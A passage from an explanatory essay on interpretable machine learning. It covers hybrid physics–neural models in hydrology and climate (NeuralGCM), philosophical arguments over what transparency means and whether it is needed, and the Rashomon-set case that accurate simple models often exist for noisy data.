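| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Nonsense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

An LSTM without any buckets scored 0.87. The single-bucket model beat the conventional model when both were combined with an LSTM, and the nonsensical hybrid beat the conventional model without an LSTM in 60% of basins. A hybrid's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its equations are right.

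The soil moisture results are also weaker evidence than they look. Even the nonsense model did well, which Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute to soil moisture depending strongly on rain and evaporation, which every model received as inputs. The same doubt applies to the evaporation estimates in the American study, although their correlation rose from 0.79 to 0.85 when the two parameters could vary. Researchers can get soil moisture from a plain LSTM too, by training a small second model to estimate it from the network's memory. An earlier study reached a correlation of 0.90 that way, but it needed soil moisture data for training, which the hybrid does not.

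A correct law can reduce accuracy if the data are wrong. The conventional hybrid did worse than predicting the average flow in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the LSTM. If a gauge misses some of the rain, a model that conserves water cannot add the missing water to the river, whereas an LSTM can learn to correct for it. *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process* also finds that enforcing the water balance appears to harm overall skill. The effect may be small, since Xia cites a mass-conserving LSTM that scores within 0.02 of the ordinary one.

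### Measuring how hard the network works

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, looked for a way to tell whether the equations in a hybrid contribute anything. They generated artificial river flows from a one-store model with three known constants, 0.8, 1.2 and 24. When they gave the hybrid the right equations, the LSTM recovered all three values and held them nearly constant. With the wrong equations, the fit was practically as good, but the parameters rose and fell with the flow. In another test, they added an unnecessary threshold to the right equations, and the LSTM set it to zero. Changes in the parameters over time can therefore reveal a wrong structure even when the fit is good, at least when the data are free of noise.

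Nobody knows the right equations for real rivers, so the team compared each hybrid with a plain LSTM. They measured the entropy of the LSTM's internal values, which is higher when the values spread more widely over time, and treated it as a measure of the network's effort. If the equations helped, entropy should be lower in the hybrids. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the 671 British basins, which suggests that adding equations usually made the LSTM's task harder. The conventional hybrid had the lowest entropy in only eight basins.

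However, entropy does not measure realism. The nonsense model usually required less effort from the LSTM than the conventional one, because the LSTM could easily work around its structure. In one basin, the LSTM bypassed most of the storage, leaving something close to a single bucket with a delay. The models also differed in accuracy, which the team acknowledges makes the comparison across all basins less clear than the artificial comparison.

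The same study shows that keeping the learned part small can have drawbacks. When only β could vary in the conventional model, the predictions were only slightly better than with constant parameters, and the entropy was higher than when all eight parameters could vary. The LSTM had to correct every fault in the model through one parameter. Feng and colleagues let only two parameters vary and their model remained accurate, but it had the added flexibility of sixteen copies of HBV.

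The physics may be more useful in rare conditions, where a network has few examples to learn from. *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025) found that hybrids and LSTMs performed similarly in most cases, but that the hybrids had slightly lower errors in the most extreme cases and could produce higher flood peaks.

### Better equations instead of a network

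If an LSTM improves a bucket model by making up for missing processes, hydrologists could try to write those processes down. Xia did this under three general rules: water is conserved; it flows from higher to lower potential and loses energy as it flows; and when a model averages varied land into a few stores, the effect of the lost detail appears as a dependence on past weather, which a few extra variables can represent.

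Xia began with a model that had 11 parameters for each catchment, the area that drains into a river. Whenever its predictions showed a particular fault, Xia took a possible explanation from the literature, turned it into an equation that obeyed the rules, and kept it if it improved predictions on data set aside for development. AI agents helped to build and test these changes. The final model has 14 state variables and 35 constant parameters per catchment, and no network that adjusts it daily. These are its median NSEs in years held back from training, next to those of two kinds of LSTM with the same inputs:

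| Country | Catchments | Xia's model | The two LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 602 | 0.863 | 0.869 and 0.862 |
| United States | 593 | 0.765 | 0.751 and 0.754 |
| Australia | 505 | 0.778 | 0.762 and 0.753 |

The Australian result is the most convincing because Xia did not use those catchments to develop the model. When Xia combined three training runs of each model, LSTMs kept a small lead of between 0.003 and 0.012.

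This suggests that the networks in the earlier hybrids supplied processes that a person could have written as equations, given enough patience and enough catchments to test them on. It also supports using a grey-box model as a diagnostic tool, as Feng and colleagues did with β, and replacing the network once someone understands what it was correcting.

### Weather and climate

Replacing the network is harder in atmospheric science. A conventional climate model divides the air into boxes, often more than 100 kilometres wide, and solves the equations of motion and heat between them. Clouds and many other processes are smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate, hand-tuned formulas. Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, kept the large-scale equations and replaced these formulas with a neural network. Their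 model, NeuralGCM, applies the same network to every vertical column of air to get rates of change for quantities such as wind, temperature and moisture, which the program adds to the rates from the equations.

Earlier hybrids used a network that was trained separately and then inserted into a climate model, where small errors could build up until the simulation drifted or crashed. NeuralGCM's network is trained inside the model, on forecasts that lengthen from 6 hours to as long as 5 days, so it can learn from the effects of its errors on the later simulated weather.

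In tests on the weather of 2020, a version of NeuralGCM that produces many possible forecasts had lower errors than the leading European ensemble for almost all variables and forecast lengths. NeuralGCM also simulated a year with 83 tropical cyclones, close to the 86 in the historical record, whereas a far more detailed physics-based model produced 40 and needed much more computing power. However, only 22 of 37 NeuralGCM simulations lasted the full 40 years without failing.

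The original NeuralGCM also had the absorption problem. Its network returned only the net change in a column's moisture, so the model could not separate rain from evaporation. A column that loses 3 millimetres of water as rain and gains 1 by evaporation has the same net change as one that loses 5 and gains 3. Measuring rain directly can help. Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024), in *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, trained a later version on satellite observations of rainfall, and it simulated extremes and the daily cycle of rain better than existing climate models.

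Climate scientists also need to know whether a hybrid works in a world warmer than its training data. Kochkov and colleagues found that the original NeuralGCM gave some of the expected responses when they warmed the sea surface by 1 or 2 degrees, but not when they warmed it by 4. In *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), Chen, Leung and colleagues ran similar tests on a version trained on satellite rainfall. Rain increased by about 4.1% per degree, compared with 3.4% in physics-based models. When the sea surface was 4 degrees warmer, the air near the surface warmed by 0.75 degrees per degree of sea warming, compared with 1.05 in physics-based models. Chen and colleagues had expected a weaker response because NeuralGCM lacks feedbacks from the land.

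The errors were more serious higher in the atmosphere. NeuralGCM cooled the air far above the tropics too much. Historically, the lower stratosphere cooled while the surface warmed, mainly because carbon dioxide rose and ozone fell. Neither gas was an input to the network, so it had apparently learned to associate a warm sea with a cold stratosphere. Chen and colleagues think the resulting cooling is probably nonphysical. The southern jet stream also moved 0.64 degrees of latitude towards the equator per degree of warming, while in the physics-based models it moved 0.38 degrees towards the pole. The physics-based models could be wrong about the jet, since nobody has observed a world 4 degrees warmer. But the cooling has a known cause that NeuralGCM does not include, and correct equations for the large-scale flow did not prevent the error.

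Some climate modellers use a discovered equation where NeuralGCM uses a neural network. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), a review of the field, reports that this worked in the atmosphere model ICON-A, but only when the modellers retuned the existing formulas along with the new one. The old settings had probably been compensating for faults in the formula that the new equation replaced, much as k compensated for part of the missing cubic term.

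## The case that transparency is undefined or often unnecessary

Climate scientists found NeuralGCM's error in the stratosphere by running it with a warmer sea, and they identified the likely cause from its list of inputs, without having to read its neural network. Some critics think people should test most models thoroughly in this way and not worry about whether anyone can read them. A separate complaint is that "interpretable" has no settled meaning, so it is unclear what people who demand interpretable models want.

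### Three meanings of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) observes that researchers often call a model interpretable without defining the word. He separates three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that a person can state, such as a question in a decision tree about whether a patient's blood pressure is over 150.
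- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training. People understand the procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution even for new data.

Many researchers say that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Lipton accepts this for algorithmic transparency, but not for simulatability or decomposability. A linear model with 10,000 variables needs 10,000 multiplications for one prediction. The pendulum network, with its 61 parameters, needs only 40 multiplications and 20 evaluations of its nonlinear function, which a person could do with a calculator.

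A linear model can also lose decomposability, because it often needs heavily processed inputs to compete with a network. Lipton cites work on hospital records in which linear models could approach a neural network's performance only with inputs of this kind. An input might be, say, the logarithm of the variation in a patient's heart rate over six hours, divided by the average for the ward. Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed readings, so at least their inputs mean something. Lipton's distinctions would sort some simple cases like this:

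| Model | Can a person work through it? | Do its parts have meanings? | Do people understand the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 5 plain measurements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, 10,000 plain measurements | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linear, 5 heavily processed inputs | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pendulum network | With patience | Only the input | No |
| Large network, raw readings | No | Only the inputs | No |

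Decision trees further complicate simulatability. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 end points, so a person can work out one prediction without being able to keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton suggests separating the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction.

Even a weight with a clear meaning can mislead. Lipton's example is that vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on which other variables are in the model. Suppose a study includes 1,000 old people and 1,000 young ones. Of the old people, 800 are vaccinated and 10% of those catch flu, compared with 20% of the rest. Of the young people, 200 are vaccinated and 2% of those catch flu, compared with 4% of the rest. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups, but overall 8.4% of vaccinated people catch flu and only 7.2% of unvaccinated people do. A linear model without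 age would therefore give vaccination a positive weight, and adding age would make the weight negative, though both models would be equally easy to read.

### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) starts from models that nearly everyone considers readable and asks what they have in common. He leaves aside whether a model is true to the world and considers only how people understand the function it computes. Even on this narrow question, he finds that people understand linear models and decision trees in different ways.

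If you know how a linear model behaves in one place, you know how it behaves everywhere. In the formula T = L + 0.92 from the pendulum search, another 10 centimetres of string always adds 0.1 seconds to the prediction. In the four-group decision tree, the effect depends on the starting length. Lengthening the string from 60 to 70 centimetres changes nothing, but lengthening it from 95 to 105 adds half a second. To understand the tree, the student has to see how it divides the whole range of lengths and what it predicts for each group. The only functions that both linear models and decision trees can represent are constants, which predict the same value for every case.

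Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single variables, and more complicated interactions. Reducing one can increase another. A generalized additive model (GAM) excludes interactions but allows almost any curve, while multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS) build curves from straight pieces but can multiply them together to represent interactions, so neither is simpler in every respect. Counting interactions would not show which model is easier to understand either, because a small tree can combine several variables and still be easy to read.

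This limits what a complexity penalty can do. An optimiser can penalise each leaf of a tree or each step in a GAM's curves, but the penalties do not show how many leaves are as hard to read as one step. MARS has the same problem within a single method, since its complexity measure adds a penalty for variables to a penalty for splits. Räz notes that no theory determines the balance between the two, so the user has to choose it for practical reasons.

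Räz nevertheless rejects the conclusion that interpretability is ill-defined. He points out that mathematicians prove different theorems by different methods and can still check whether each proof works. Similarly, people can state exactly what they understand about a linear model or a decision tree without one definition that covers both.

Rudin also accepts that there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability, because what makes a model interpretable depends on the field. Sparsity helps with tabular data, since people can handle only about seven things at once, but it may not help in other fields. A doctor adding up points at a bedside needs a short scorecard, while a hydrologist may accept a longer model if it conserves the mass of water. Rudin holds that a modeller can still choose a constraint that suits the users and build it into the training. *On the Relationship Between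 Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) follows her approach and treats interpretability as relative to a particular person as well as a particular task.

This reply works as long as people say which constraint they mean. Lipton likewise says that any claim about interpretability should fix a definition. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does this in practice. It still calls the term ill-defined, but it uses Lipton's three notions to classify models and limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can work through them. The conceptual objection is therefore a good reason to distrust claims of interpretability that come without a definition, but not a reason to stop building models that people can read. The objection would apply much more strongly to a law that required "interpretable" models without saying for whom or in what sense.

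### Testing instead of understanding

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan objects on more practical grounds that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination or justifying a decision. She argues that calling the difficulty a "black box problem" confuses one possible solution with the problem itself, which makes other solutions easier to overlook. She would rather people name the goal and then consider every way to reach it.

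For example, a bank that wants to know whether its model uses an applicant's sex can change that entry in thousands of records and see whether the predictions change, although this will not reveal whether the model uses another variable as a proxy for sex. It can also compare error rates for men and women. Neither test requires anyone to inspect the model's internal workings. But both require access to the model or its results, and outsiders could not run COMPAS on altered records, so Krishnan's argument works better for complicated models than for secret ones.

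Reading a model may also fail to justify its output. According to *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper, Krishnan compares this to someone explaining an answer by describing which of their neurons fired. The description could be completely accurate and still give no reason to believe the answer. This is a fair criticism of methods that trace activity through a network, but it applies less to a scorecard, whose points a doctor can compare with medical evidence. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

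In medicine, testing can support a treatment that nobody fully understands. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise patients' moods, although researchers are still unsure how it works. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually refuted that theory. Researchers also expected high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because the people taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths. In the last two cases, a plausible explanation made a needlessly severe or harmful treatment look reasonable until researchers tested it.

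On this view, a hospital should treat a model much like a drug, approving it for a stated use after a trial against current practice and then continuing to check its results. Insisting on a readable model would harm patients if that model missed more cancers than the best black box.

The comparison with drugs has limits because a drug stays the same from one hospital to the next, while a model's inputs can change with the scanner, the patients or the way staff keep records. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote considers opacity a problem in medicine when it undermines either a model's ability to work in new settings or doctors' ability to make good decisions with it. A doctor who cannot tell when to overrule an accurate model may make worse decisions with it than its accuracy suggests. Trials can measure both effects, but only if they include several hospitals and test doctors and the model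 together. A review by Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI tool that lacks an explanation.

### The asthma patients

Ordinary testing can miss a model's dangers, as a case Lipton takes from medical research shows. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors treated pneumonia patients with asthma more aggressively and so fewer of them died. But if a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would give these patients less treatment and put them in danger.

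Tests on held-back records would not have exposed this, because those patients had received the same aggressive treatment. A trial could have, but only by putting patients at risk. A doctor reading a transparent model could have noticed the low risk it assigned to patients with asthma and objected immediately.

Sceptics can reply that the model correctly predicted who would die under existing care, and that the mistake was to use it for a different question. A hospital that approved it only for the original question would have been safe without inspecting how it worked. They are right, but the staff would have had to realise that the two questions were different, which the strange result for asthma makes much easier to see. That result helps only people who already know that asthma is dangerous, and a similar error involving an unfamiliar variable could easily go unnoticed.

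### What physicists need from a model

Gambhir and colleagues agree with the sceptics that not every scientific model has to be readable. They distinguish a model's readability from people's ability to connect what it has learned to existing scientific knowledge.

A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Astronomers describe how dark matter is spread around a galaxy with a short formula whose parameters they understand, but they cannot explain why the formula has that shape. At the other extreme, physicists calculate the behaviour of quarks on a grid of points in space and time. The theory behind the calculation is explicit, but the calculation itself is far too complicated to follow. Gambhir and colleagues plot various scientific goals by how much they need each property:

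| Goal | Need to follow the model | Need to connect it to known science |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a discovery | High | High |
| Making a workflow others can reproduce | High | Lower |
| Simulating from basic laws | Lower | High |
| Replacing a slow simulation with a fast surrogate | Lower | High |

A surrogate is a model trained to imitate a simulation that takes too long to run. It can be a black box because the original simulation already contains the science, and researchers can check the surrogate by running the original again. They still need to know where the surrogate will stop working. Suppose a student trains a network to replace the slow calculation of the period of a pendulum with a rigid rod. The training data cover swings of up to 90 degrees from vertical, where the period is 18% longer than the formula for small swings predicts. At 170 degrees it is 144% longer, because the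 pendulum nearly comes to rest close to the top. The training data would not reliably teach the network about this rise. A student who knows the physics would expect trouble there and run the original calculation instead, without looking at the network's parameters.

To make a discovery, physicists need to see what the model contains. Gambhir and colleagues imagine that a symbolic regression on gravitational data returns Newton's term, −GMm/r, plus a small extra term, α/r³. A physicist before Einstein could blame the way the program measured simplicity, trust the result less, or suspect that Newton's theory was incomplete. A low error would not show which response was right, so the physicist would have to see the extra term and work out what else it implied.

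The review goes further, saying that every scientific use needs at least one of the two properties. One of its arguments is that a table of the training data would have no error on those data and yet predict nothing new. This does not weaken the sceptics' case, since any test on held-back data would reveal the table's failure. A better argument is that even good results on held-back data do not show whether a model will work under other conditions. Newton's formula gives some indication of its limits, because the predicted force grows without bound as the distance approaches zero.

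AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a difficult case for the physicists' claim. They list it among models with neither property, but add that its design draws on a known fact: parts of a protein that sit close together tend to have related histories of mutation. They also conjecture that any model with predictive value must have some aspect that people can explain or partly interpret. This makes their claim hard to refute, because they can take a black box's success as evidence that such an explanation exists. The claim also requires so little of a model that a sceptic could accept it and keep using AlphaFold.

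The physicists and Krishnan give similar practical advice. Gambhir and colleagues tell researchers to decide in advance what they would do with an explanation. If no explanation would make them change the model, trust it less or investigate further, they probably don't need one. Researchers also have to test how well a model serves its final purpose. In particle physics, many networks classify jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, but the labels are usually only a step towards measuring something else. Much of the apparent gain from a better classifier disappears by the final measurement.

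### Where testing is enough

Testing can replace transparency when people want only a model's answers and can check them under the conditions in which they will use the model. This covers fast surrogate models within their tested range, searches for compounds that a laboratory will then test, and many diagnostic tools that have passed good trials.

The argument that transparency is unnecessary does not cover predictions that nobody can check in time, such as the climate of a much warmer world. It is also unreliable when acting on the predictions changes the outcomes, as it would have for the asthma patients. A scientist who claims to have found a law has to show the law. A defendant who wants to contest a risk score needs to know how it applies to their case, and the score's average accuracy does not show that.

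Even where testing is enough, it gives no reason to prefer a black box to a scorecard that performs equally well in the same trial. The practical objection to transparency is therefore strongest where the black box is clearly more accurate.

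## Does an accurate simple model usually exist?

Researchers can insist on a transparent model without losing accuracy if one exists that predicts as well as the best black box. Rudin and her collaborators think one usually does for noisy tabular data. They reason that when many different models fit the data about equally well, which is called the Rashomon effect, some of them are probably simple. If they are right, researchers could judge whether a simple model is worth searching for before they start.

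### Counting the good models

Suppose F is a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to seven levels, and L̂(f) is the error of a model f on the training data. If f̂ is the model in F with the lowest error, the Rashomon set contains every model f in F for which

L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ

where θ is a margin that the user chooses. If the best tree is wrong 30% of the time and θ is 0.05, the set contains every tree that is wrong no more than 35% of the time. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon ratio as the size of this set divided by the size of F. For classes with infinitely many models, such as linear equations, they compare volumes instead of counting.

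The earlier example of a chemical reaction shows how noise affects the ratio. The reaction works when temperature and acidity are both high or both low. There are four combinations of the two variables, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules that predict success or failure for each combination. Suppose that the combinations are equally common and that a certain share of runs break the pattern by chance. With θ at five percentage points, the Rashomon set grows like this:

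| Runs that break the pattern | Error of the best rule | Good rules (out of 16) | Rashomon ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 6% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 5 | 31% |
| 45% | 45% | 11 | 69% |

Without noise, reversing the prediction for one combination adds 25 points of error. When 45% of runs break the pattern, it adds only 2.5 points, because the reversed prediction is right almost as often as the original. The 11 good rules then include very simple ones, such as "predict success if the temperature is high" and "always predict success", but both are right only half the time. The best rule is right 55% of the time, so the five-point margin is as large as its entire improvement over guessing. A Rashomon set can therefore be large because there is little to learn from the data, and θ has to be small compared with the best model's improvement over guessing.

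### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr begin with an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample from the complex one. Suppose the complex class has 100,000 models, 1% of them good, and someone draws 526 at random. The chance that every draw misses the good models is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%, so the sample contains at least one good model with a probability of about 99.5%. In general, a sample of m models contains a good one with a probability of at least 1 − ε if the Rashomon ratio is at least

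1 − ε^(1/m)

For a probability of 99%, ε is 0.01 and the formula gives these values:

| Models in the simple class | Rashomon ratio needed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5% |
| 526 | 0.87% |
| 1,000 | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 0.046% |
| 100,000 | 0.0046% |

(The three researchers report much lower percentages for some of these cases, but those percentages do not follow from their formula.) *On the Rashomon ratio of infinite hypothesis sets* (2024) instead argues that a learner needs less training when the ratio is large.

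In practice, nobody gets readable models by drawing complex ones at random, so a second theorem replaces the random draw with two assumptions. One is that every good complex model has a simple model within some small distance δ. The other is that the loss, the measure of error, is smooth, meaning that moving a distance δ changes it by at most K × δ for some constant K. For yes-or-no predictions, the distance could be the share of cases on which two models disagree. K is then 1, because two models that disagree on 2% of cases cannot differ in error by more than two percentage points.

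We can pick good complex models that are all more than 2δ apart. Each has a simple model within δ, and no two can share one, because they would then be at most 2δ apart. There are therefore at least as many simple models close to the Rashomon set as there are widely spaced models inside it, and a larger set usually has room for more widely spaced models. These simple models may be slightly less accurate than the complex models near them. The proof puts their errors within θ + Kδ of the best, or within θ if the set also includes everything within δ of the models picked. With θ at five points and δ at 2%, the first bound is seven points.

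### What the theorems assume

The argument depends heavily on the covering assumption. Rudin and colleagues defend it in their 2024 paper on the grounds that any set of boosted trees is equivalent to one deeper tree, but that tree may be impossible to read. If 20 small trees each test a different yes-or-no condition and their outputs are added, the equivalent single tree could need 20 levels and about a million end points.

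Semenova, Rudin and Parr cite results from approximation theory in support of covering, but these results raise the same difficulty. One concerns models that divide the inputs into N fixed regions and predict a constant in each. With d inputs, the bound on the error is proportional to N^(−1/d), so halving the bound takes twice as many regions with one input but 1,024 times as many with ten. A small tree is therefore likely to come close to a complicated model only if the complicated model depends mainly on a few inputs or changes little across large regions.

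In the random-sampling theorem, "simple" means only that the class contains fewer models. A class consisting of a single neural network with a billion fixed weights would be as simple as possible by this measure. In learning theory, smaller classes are better because choosing among fewer models leaves less room for overfitting, or fitting accidents of the training data. To get a readable model from the theorems, someone has to choose a readable class first and then show that it covers the complex one. Semenova, Rudin and Parr give the example of scorecards within the larger class of linear models.

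The random-sampling theorem also concerns the true Rashomon set, which depends on errors over all possible future cases, which nobody can observe. The training data are a reasonable guide to the true error of a single model chosen in advance. With 1,000 cases, there is at least a 99.3% chance that its true error is no more than five percentage points above its measured error. That guarantee does not hold for thousands of models at once, or for a model chosen because it fitted the data well. Once researchers have a simple model, they can test it on new data and no longer need the theorem.

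### How noise could produce simple models

Why should a data set have many good models at all? Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, propose an explanation in four steps:

1. Noise makes errors more variable. If a model is wrong with probability L, the variance for each case is L(1 − L), which is 0.09 for an error of 10% and 0.21 for an error of 30%.
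2. Higher variance makes the training error a worse guide to the error on new cases.
3. Analysts notice the gap when they test on held-back data, so they switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class are good, which makes it more likely that an even simpler model will do.

For the second step, they prove a bound on how far a good model's true error can exceed its training error. With 95% confidence, the difference is at most

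(2/3n) log(20R) + √[(2σ²/n) log(20R)]

where n is the number of cases, R is the number of models in the true Rashomon set and σ² is the largest variance among them. For 1,000 cases and 10,000 good models, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.21 raises the bound from 5.5 to 8.0 points. With 100,000 cases it rises only from 0.5 to 0.7 points. Noise therefore gives analysts much less reason to simplify when they have a lot of data.

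The argument depends mostly on the third step, because only its test on held-back data shows that the simpler class is accurate enough. The ratio in the fourth step compares models with the best one in the simpler class, which could be much worse than the best complex model. To check the third step, Semenova, Chen and colleagues reversed some of the recorded outcomes in four real data sets. As they reversed more, the CART trees that did best on held-back data became shallower, and the best boosted models used fewer trees, although a smaller boosted model can still be a black box. For the fourth step, they calculated the ratio on 19 data sets and found that it fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more variables.

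Noise also has a more direct effect, which does not depend on the amount of data. If a model is wrong with probability L and a share ρ of outcomes are reversed at random, its new error is

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)L

Differences between models are therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ. With a quarter of the outcomes reversed, a model that was eight points worse than the best is only four points worse, so it enters a Rashomon set with a margin of five points. In experiments on 12 data sets, Semenova and colleagues reversed up to 25% of the outcomes and counted all the good trees with up to four levels. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. Even before any outcomes were reversed, noisy data sets such as the COMPAS records had more good trees than clean ones. The team acknowledges that the evidence linking noise to the size of the set is mostly experimental.

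The source of the noise matters to a scientist. If a clinic has recorded a quarter of its diagnoses wrongly, the two models in this example differ by four points in predicting the records but by eight in predicting who is ill. The simpler model looks nearly as good only because of the recording errors. If the noise is real chance, such as whether a patient catches an infection, there is no hidden correct answer, and the four-point difference is the one that counts.

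### Rudin's reply to Breiman

In the 2025 reply to Breiman, Rudin argues that a large Rashomon effect and a conflict between accuracy and simplicity (Breiman's Occam dilemma) generally cannot occur on the same data. Her best historical example is Hoadley's work on credit scoring. He found that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on held-out data, and that nothing he added improved on the scorecard.

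Rudin limits the claim to problems that have enough noise and in which a simple class of models can represent the complex class well. She regards noisy and noise-free problems as practically separate fields. Large neural networks dominate computer vision and language, which she counts as noise-free. She says complicated methods have made hardly any difference on noisy data such as the New York manhole records.

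She counts a model as simple if it fits, roughly, on an index card or a sheet of paper, which includes GAMs and optimised trees. She doubts that age should have a linear effect in any health or criminal justice model. A GAM can instead let the risk of reoffending fall with age and then level off.

Even with these limits, Rudin's wording is stronger than the theorems. She writes that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" the dilemma, but some noise does not always ensure that an accurate simple model exists. In the reaction example with moderate noise, the best rule was wrong 10% of the time, while every one-variable rule was wrong half the time. That is a difficult case, but scientists do encounter interactions like this.

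Noise is one source of large Rashomon sets, but the 2024 paper also mentions problems in which the groups are so far apart that many different boundaries separate them. Its example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which almost any method works well. "Works well" is a fairly loose standard here, since Breiman's random forest was much more accurate than a single tree on handwritten digits.

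### Evidence from 52 data sets

Semenova, Rudin and Parr looked for these patterns in 52 public data sets, 38 for predicting categories and 14 for predicting numbers. They increased the complexity of the models, using trees of one to seven levels or polynomials of degree one to eight. In every data set, the results followed all or part of the same curve. At first the best training error fell while the ratio stayed about the same. Then the error levelled off and the ratio dropped sharply. The corner between these stretches marks the simplest class of models that fits about as well as the larger classes.

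This shows that extra levels eventually stop helping, but not that a small tree can match a large black box. To compare them, the researchers ran logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines on the 38 data sets with categories. Where the Rashomon ratio was largest, the five methods' training accuracies were within about five percentage points of each other, and each method did similarly well on new cases. A five-point difference can still matter a great deal, since in Breiman's breast cancer test the forest halved the errors by improving accuracy only three percentage points.

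The ratios are hard to interpret. The largest were around 10⁻³⁹, so by the sampling formula a simple class would need more than 10³⁹ models for a 99% chance of containing a good one. But good trees may not have been rare in any useful sense. A full tree with seven levels has 128 end points, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to mark them all "yes" or "no". Even if every choice of questions produced a good tree with exactly one way of marking the end points, the ratio would be only 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Adding irrelevant variables to the data also lowers the ratio without removing any good models.

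In ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, the volume of the Rashomon set does not depend on the outcomes, so replacing every outcome with a random number would leave it unchanged. Rashomon ratios can therefore help to compare data sets under the same conditions, but they do not give the probability that a readable model will be accurate.

Because the ratio also takes a lot of computation to calculate, Semenova, Rudin and Parr suggest a rule of thumb that if very different algorithms get similar scores, the Rashomon set may be large and a simple model is worth looking for. Their experiments mainly support the converse, that algorithms get similar scores when the set is large. Some data sets with similar scores had a small measured ratio.

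The loan records from the FICO contest illustrate the rule. In the 2024 paper, seven methods were right between 69.7% and 73.8% of the time. Scrambling one credit-risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18% but that of logistic regression by only 2%, so the methods had not all found the same model. The most accurate of the seven was transparent. When a transparent method is among those that score well, we already know that an accurate simple model exists. If only black boxes score alike, the rule is much weaker evidence, because they may all be picking up the same complicated pattern.

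### Finding and listing the good models

Even when a simple model exists, people may be unable to find it. Searching for the best sparse tree or rule list can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Newer programs solve many practical cases, and some return the whole Rashomon set instead of one model.

A program called TreeFARMS searches for sparse trees with the same kind of shortcut that CORELS uses for rule lists, but it keeps every tree whose total of error and penalty is within a set margin of the best. Suppose the best total is 0.34 and the margin is 0.02, so a tree's total can be at most 0.36. If each end point adds 0.01 to the penalty, a tree with 37 end points would exceed that limit even with no errors, because its penalty alone is 0.37. The program can therefore skip every tree of that size or larger. On one version of the COMPAS data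 it found 1,365 trees, which users can browse with a tool called TimberTrek.

Linear models need another approach because their weights can take infinitely many values. Semenova, Chen and colleagues count two models as one if they make the same prediction for every case in the data. Their program first ignores the cases that every good model gets right, since these cannot distinguish between good models. For the remaining cases, it builds up the possible combinations of predictions and abandons a combination as soon as it finds that no good model could produce it.

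A GAM also has infinitely many possible curves, so a program has to describe the set of good ones instead of listing them. With a single weight w, the error near the best value ŵ is roughly the minimum plus a(w − ŵ)², where a measures how quickly the fit gets worse. If we accept errors up to θ above the minimum, all weights within √(θ/a) of ŵ are good. For example, if ŵ is 2, a is 0.2 and θ is 0.05, weights from 1.5 to 2.5 are good. With several weights, the good values fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. This description is exact for ridge regression and approximate for GAMs that predict yes or no. If a doctor objects that a risk curve falls where it should rise, the program can search the ellipsoid for weights that make it rise there.

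According to the 2024 paper, these programs take minutes on most problems of reasonable size. For rule-based models, however, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) write in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* that existing methods scale poorly as the margin, the number of candidate rules or the permitted length increases. For black boxes, researchers can only sample the set, for example by retraining on different random selections of the data.

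If no simple model is accurate for every case, a modeller can use rules for some cases and a black box for the rest. Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested such hybrids on three data sets. The choice among almost equally accurate hybrids could affect whether a person got a decision based on readable rules. The hybrids also sent some demographic groups to the black box much more often than others.

### Which scientific problems are noisy enough?

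How noisy a problem is depends on both the subject and what researchers measure. Survival after an illness or the number of birds in a wood depends on many things nobody records, so a simple model has a good chance of competing with a complex one. Semenova, Chen and colleagues cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the labels in real data sets are noisy, but the reaction example shows that noise near the bottom of that range may not help simple models at all.

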